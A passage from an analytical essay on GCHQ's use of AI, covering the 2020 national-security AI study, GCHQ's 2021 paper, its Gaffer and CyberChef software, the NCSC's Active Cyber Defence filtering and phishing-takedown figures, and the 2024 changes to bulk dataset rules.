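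Even so, a written justification suits a search that one analyst runs for one reason better than it suits a model that runs continuously over a whole data set or passes its results to another model. Babuta and colleagues worried that such combinations could create a "cumulative intrusion risk" much greater than that of each system alone. They wanted the agencies to monitor this risk.

Training creates a further difficulty because an attacker can sometimes work backwards from a trained model to estimate the data behind it, or establish whether that data included a particular person's records. Some legal scholars conclude that keeping such a model can amount to keeping personal data, while others say that the model is only a tool and contains no personal data. Babuta and colleagues thought the risk of attack was lower for the agencies because their models would run in secure environments. This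 is a reasonable argument about leaks, but it doesn't settle whether an agency that has to delete a data set may keep a model it trained on it.

Many ethical principles for AI already existed (the study listed 19 examples of guidance), but there was little agreement on how to put them into practice. The study therefore recommended guidance written specifically for national security, and did not propose a new regulator or law. Staff would assess the effects on privacy and human rights at the start of every AI project, test each tool under real operating conditions, and check for discrimination throughout its life. Senior managers would need to understand a tool's limits well enough to answer for its use.

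IPCO would remain the main overseer and could bring in outside experts for confidential discussions. It was unclear whether it was ready for the extra work. Its inspectorate had reached full strength only in January 2019, and the organisation as a whole was still short of staff at the end of that year.

### What GCHQ took up in 2021

GCHQ wrote in its February 2021 paper that it had funded the study and took the findings into account in designing its AI systems. Its commitment to augmented intelligence is the clearest sign of the study's influence. GCHQ also repeated, almost word for word, the recommendation that people without technical skills should be able to interpret a system's margins of error.

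GCHQ's objections to prediction were not quite as strong as the researchers'. It said that software was "not yet" good enough to make independent decisions about people, which suggests that better software might change its answer. Better software would not remove two of the researchers' main objections, the small number of past attacks and the lack of a consistent profile. GCHQ also said that AI could learn to identify "valuable behavioural indicators". That is compatible with augmented intelligence if an analyst makes the decision, but it leaves more room for behavioural analysis than the study's conclusion might suggest.

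GCHQ gave a fairly good partial answer to the legal gap, because it assesses the training and use of AI separately, which gives the analysis its own check. But GCHQ carries out these assessments itself, subject to IPCO's audits, and the paper does not describe any outside approval of a new analytical method before its first use. GCHQ also did not address whether a trained model counts as retained data.

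GCHQ did less about cumulative intrusion. It mentioned the risk as one that "some fear", but did not set out a way to measure or monitor it. Janjeva and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2020 study, were still calling for this monitoring in 2023. They suggested an organisation could start by counting its automated systems, tracking how much data they process and mapping how they feed into one another.

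More detailed guidance came four years after GCHQ's paper, in the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel. The aid lists questions for each stage of a model's life, including why a simpler rules-based method would not be enough and whether one model's results go into another without human intervention. It is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, and IPCO (2025) notes that the panel's advice cannot constrain the Judicial Commissioners' decisions.

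## What partnerships, staff, software and cyber defence figures show

GCHQ's partnership with the Alan Turing Institute predates GCHQ leaders' public statements about AI. On 4 August 2015, about two weeks after the institute began operations, the two organisations announced that they had agreed in principle to cooperate on training and research. GCHQ (2015) said the work would cover methods of data analysis for "open access and commercial environments". The agreement therefore excluded secret work, though GCHQ could presumably use any published method on its own data later.

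Neither organisation presented this as an AI project. GCHQ wrote of "big data" and analytics. AI appears in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the institute's launch only as the subject of the first director's doctorate. The institute added AI to its remit in 2017, so some of what later looked like a turn to AI may have been the same kind of research under a newer name.

It's also hard to tell how much money GCHQ put into the partnership. The Cambridge announcement lists £42 million from the government over five years, £25 million from the five founding universities and £10 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, but gives no sum for GCHQ.

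In June 2017 the Alan Turing Institute formed a defence and security partnership that included GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges* (2018), from the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes one public product of this work, a project at a Turing study week. About seventy university researchers took part in the week, and Dstl asked whether machine learning could find software flaws that a hacker might exploit. Dstl expected to apply the results in real situations but did not publish any in its announcement. The project shows that GCHQ's partners were trying out machine learning on a problem that matters to GCHQ. But the project was Dstl's, and a week of academic research does not show that any tool came into daily use.

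### Staff, computing and software

In its 2021 paper, GCHQ described an "industry-facing AI Lab" that builds prototypes to test where AI could help its missions. It was also "investing heavily" in cloud computing, partly to make AI possible, and wrote that this was "already yielding new operational capabilities". This is one of the paper's few claims about results GCHQ already had, but it concerns cloud computing in general, and faster access to storage and processors helps almost any kind of analysis, not only AI.

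GCHQ also wrote that data science was "no longer a niche specialism, but a substantial part of our workforce", and that it was creating career structures for data scientists. It gave no headcount or budget, so "substantial" could mean a hundred people or a thousand, and many of them may have done statistics without any machine learning.

The new office in Manchester is even weaker evidence. When Fleming announced it in April 2018, GCHQ said the office would create hundreds of jobs and give it access to "tech savvy" recruits, but did not say how many staff there would work on AI. GCHQ later opened an Innovation Co-operation Lab in the city, where government and private companies learn from each other.

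Translation software is the best candidate for an AI tool that GCHQ used before its public change of tone. Press coverage of the 2021 paper reported that the agency had used basic forms of AI, such as translation software, for years. This is plausible for an organisation that intercepts messages in many languages, and it suggests that GCHQ already had some experience with AI in 2016. However, "for years" does not specify when that use began, and older translation programs often relied on dictionaries and grammar rules written by people, so GCHQ's early translation software may not have used machine learning.

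GCHQ's open-source software is easier to examine, because anyone can read the code. In December 2015 the agency released Gaffer, a database for very large graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as telephone numbers and the calls between them. Gaffer stores facts about each point and link, and can combine those facts as new data arrives. If one number calls another 500 times, the database can keep a single link with a running count and the dates of the first and last calls, which saves space and makes searches faster. An analyst can then search for everything connected to a given number within a certain period.

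Gaffer's summaries are useful for the pattern analysis that GCHQ did with bulk data and could be used to train a machine learning model, but Gaffer itself doesn't need machine learning to work. CyberChef, a tool that GCHQ released in 2016 for decoding and converting data, also works mainly through operations that a programmer has defined. Both releases are good evidence that GCHQ was skilled at handling data at scale before or around the start of the period, but they provide little evidence of AI.

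### How Active Cyber Defence works

The NCSC has published far more about Active Cyber Defence than GCHQ has about any intelligence system. The programme began when Hannigan and Ciaran Martin, later the NCSC's chief executive, asked Ian Levy, a technical expert at GCHQ, what he would do at a national level to make Britain safer online. Levy proposed 12 actions, which later became seven strands of work. They included making email harder to forge, scanning government websites for weaknesses, filtering web addresses and removing malicious sites.

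When someone clicks on a link, their computer sends the site's name to a server, which returns the numerical address needed to connect. Public bodies that have joined the filtering service, called Protective DNS, use a server run for the NCSC by Nominet, the company that manages .uk addresses. If the name is on a list of known malicious sites, this server withholds the address and the computer cannot connect.

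The same check can stop malicious software already inside a network from contacting its controllers, because the software also often has to look up an address. The blocked requests then help the organisation find the infected machine. In July 2019 one organisation made 18,000 requests for sites linked to a single family of malware. Its staff traced the requests to a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that one of their developers was using, and deleted it.

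Hannigan thought the filter might be the most controversial part of the programme, since critics could portray it as censorship. Ministers wanted to avoid comparisons with China's national firewall, so the NCSC tested its measures on government first, and any extension to the public was to include an easy way to opt out. By early 2019 the filter covered government but not private citizens.

The second service removes malicious sites. Netcraft, a private company, looks for sites anywhere in the world that imitate a British government body, and for malicious sites hosted in Britain, whoever they imitate. Most are phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords or bank details. Netcraft asks the site's host or owner to take it down. It also submits the address to the lists that web browsers use to warn their users, which gives some protection while the site is still up.

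Netcraft cannot delete the site itself, so how quickly it comes down depends on the host. The median life of a fake government site fell from 42 hours in 2016 to 10 hours in the programme's first full year. It then rose to 15 hours in 2019 and 21 hours in 2020, according to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report on 2020. By the middle of 2020, one hosting company, NameCheap, was typically taking more than 60 hours to remove a site. By December it hosted over 60% of the fake government campaigns. The NCSC thought NameCheap's slow response had probably attracted them.

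### Blocked sites and Britain's share of phishing

In his April 2018 speech, Fleming said that the filter had blocked access to more than 2,000 malicious domains (site names) in the previous week. This is consistent with Nominet's *Cyber Defence*, which gives an average of over 10,000 a month, or about 2,300 a week, and more if the same names recur from week to week. In one week of December 2017 the service blocked 273,329 requests, 5,768 of them unique, so Fleming's figure was not unusually high.

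The NCSC's *2018 Annual Review* (2018) reports that the service blocked attempts to reach "over 30 million malicious websites". At roughly 10,000 domains a month, that figure must count attempts, and one infected computer can make thousands of them. In 2019 the service handled 142 billion requests and blocked 80 million, which involved 175,000 different domains. Some of those requests came from security products checking their own lists of bad sites rather than from attacks. The NCSC warned that such totals are hard to interpret because success could raise the number of blocks, by stopping more malicious activity, or lower it, by driving attackers elsewhere.

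Britain's share of global phishing also fell, from 5.3% in June 2016 to 2.4% in July 2018, according to the NCSC. Holyrood's *National Cyber Security Centre programme prevents millions of cyber attacks* gives 3.1% for November 2017. Fleming later announced a drop below 2%, from a slightly higher starting figure of 5.4%, according to Information Age's *GCHQ Director, Jeremy Fleming's, speech on cyber security*. The share did not stay below 2% for long. It was about 2% at the end of both 2018 and 2019, and still 2% in the NCSC's *Annual Review 2022*.

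Fleming credited automation for the fall in Britain's share of hosted phishing, but the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report on 2019 attributes it to the growth of phishing in the rest of the world. The number of phishing campaigns hosted in Britain had stayed largely static since 2016.

This growth alone could explain the fall in Britain's share. Hannigan cites an estimate that global phishing rose by 50% in the programme's first year. If it rose by another 50% in the second year, which is an assumption, it would have reached 2.25 times its original level. Even with no change in the number of British sites, their share would then have fallen from 5.3% to just under 2.4%, almost exactly the figure that the NCSC reported for July 2018.

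The programme may still have worked. Without it, phishing in Britain might have grown as fast as it did elsewhere, and keeping the number flat while the world total more than doubled would be a considerable achievement. But the number may have stayed flat for other reasons. Criminals may have moved to cheaper or slower hosts abroad for reasons of their own, and British hosting companies may have improved their security anyway. In its report on 2018, the NCSC suggested that criminals were finding it harder to obtain servers and addresses for their attacks. A year later it said it had no evidence of a systemic change that would support this.

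Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) says "rapid and effective takedown" has contributed to the fall. That claim seems fair, although Netcraft is describing its own service. A proper test would need a comparison with similar countries that had no such programme.

The share also depends on where criminals host their sites, and a site hosted abroad can defraud people in Britain just as easily. Phishing that imitated the British government more than doubled in 2020, from 4,471 campaigns to 11,286, though some of the increase may reflect the pandemic or a wider search. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had fallen from the 16th most imitated brand in the world in 2016 to the 146th by the time of Fleming's speech. The NCSC attributed this largely to takedowns and to controls that let email providers reject forged messages. But it also saw a corresponding rise in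 fake messages about television licences and vehicle tax, and thought criminals might have switched to easier targets. In 2020 HMRC was again the most imitated government brand, with over 4,000 campaigns.

The number of takedowns is even weaker evidence of whether Britain was safer. It rose from 45,603 campaigns in 2019 to 700,595 in 2020, mainly because the NCSC started removing new types of site, such as fake shops and investment scams with false celebrity endorsements. Without the new types, the 2020 total was 91,629, about twice the 2019 figure.

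### Fixed rules and machine learning

Almost every part of this programme that the NCSC described in detail ran on fixed rules. The filter checks a name against a list. Email protection checks whether a message meets standards the address's owner has set. Website scans look for known faults, such as an expired security certificate. None of these measures needs machine learning, though they are highly automated and protected an estimated 2.2 million public sector workers by the end of 2019.

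The lists can still contain the results of more advanced work. In 2019 the NCSC used several main sources, public and private, including its own short list of particularly serious threats. In December 2019 it added 5,622 domains from its own intelligence to the filter, helped by new ways of declassifying secret material in volume. GCHQ's analysts or its commercial suppliers may have used machine learning to find some of these domains, but the NCSC's figures do not separate any such domains from those found by other means.

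The report on 2019 describes one proper machine learning experiment. Some malware generates long series of site names by formula and tries them until it reaches its controllers. Defenders have to anticipate all of the names, although the criminals need to register only a few. Names made by combining ordinary words are harder to detect because they look normal. NCSC data scientists trained software to recognise names from three malware families by features such as length, number of digits and similarity between words. They used the 10,000 most popular legitimate sites for comparison.

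A single model for all three families found about 87% of the generated names, and about 87% of the names it flagged were correct. When each family had its own model, every model found at least 99.6% of its family's names, and between 96.9% and 99.8% of the names each model flagged were correct.

The results are strong, but the test was fairly easy. Public bodies look up many legitimate sites far more obscure than the 10,000 most popular, so the models would probably raise more false alarms on live traffic. The models also need examples from a malware family before they can recognise it. The NCSC still found the method useful, because its suppliers' lists often contain only some of the names that a formula can produce, and a model trained on those names can find many more. Generated names accounted for 25 million of the 80 million blocks in 2019, but the NCSC did not report how many of those,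 if any, resulted from the models.

NCSC staff also used machine learning to find government sites that nobody had told them about. For another project, they mapped the working relationships between public bodies by counting how often pairs of them looked up each other's sites. The NCSC called that count a "simple metric", and it is ordinary statistics. By the end of 2019, the NCSC had data scientists and used some machine learning in its analysis, but its blocking still relied on lists.

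This is consistent with Killworth's remark in January 2019 that the programme would need "greater use" of AI. A filter without machine learning also suited the attacks of the time. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in 2019 that none of the roughly 600 incidents it dealt with each year involved an adversary using AI to break in (Batey, 2019, *DSEI 2019*). Attackers still got in with very simple techniques, and he had seen them use AI only for narrower tasks, such as sorting stolen data to choose their next targets. A list of bad addresses is a cheap and effective answer to simple attacks, so the lack of machine learning in the filter does not show that GCHQ lacked the skill to add it.

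### Whether the 2016 Act slowed the training of models

The law may also have held the agencies back. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency needed a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, even if the data was publicly available, such as a collection of articles or videos. A private company could download the same data and train a model on it without approval from a minister or a judge.

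The agencies argued that this burden was out of proportion to the harm and made it harder to develop machine learning tools. David Anderson, who had examined the bulk powers in 2016, reviewed the Act in 2023 and largely accepted their case. He recommended lighter rules for data in which people have a low or no reasonable expectation of privacy.

Parliament adopted the idea in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. A Judicial Commissioner can now approve a whole category of such data, and the agency can then authorise individual datasets within it without a minister's warrant for each one. The Act lists factors to consider, including whether people made the information public themselves. It also extended ordinary warrants for bulk personal datasets from six months to twelve.

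Liberty, Privacy International and other campaign groups objected that a "low" expectation of privacy was too vague a test. Someone who posts a photograph for friends or customers has not agreed to let an intelligence agency collect it, and millions of harmless posts can reveal a great deal once software combines them. The objection is serious because machine learning is good at combining data. It applies less to material such as academic papers or audiobooks, where the agencies' argument is strongest.

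The agencies had an interest in looser rules, but Anderson had access to secret material and had criticised their evidence before, so his agreement makes it likely that the 2016 rules had delayed some training by 2023. It is much less clear how much training they delayed before 2021. They were also only part of the legal picture, since the lighter rules do not cover communications that GCHQ obtains through bulk interception, the data it had most trouble keeping up with.
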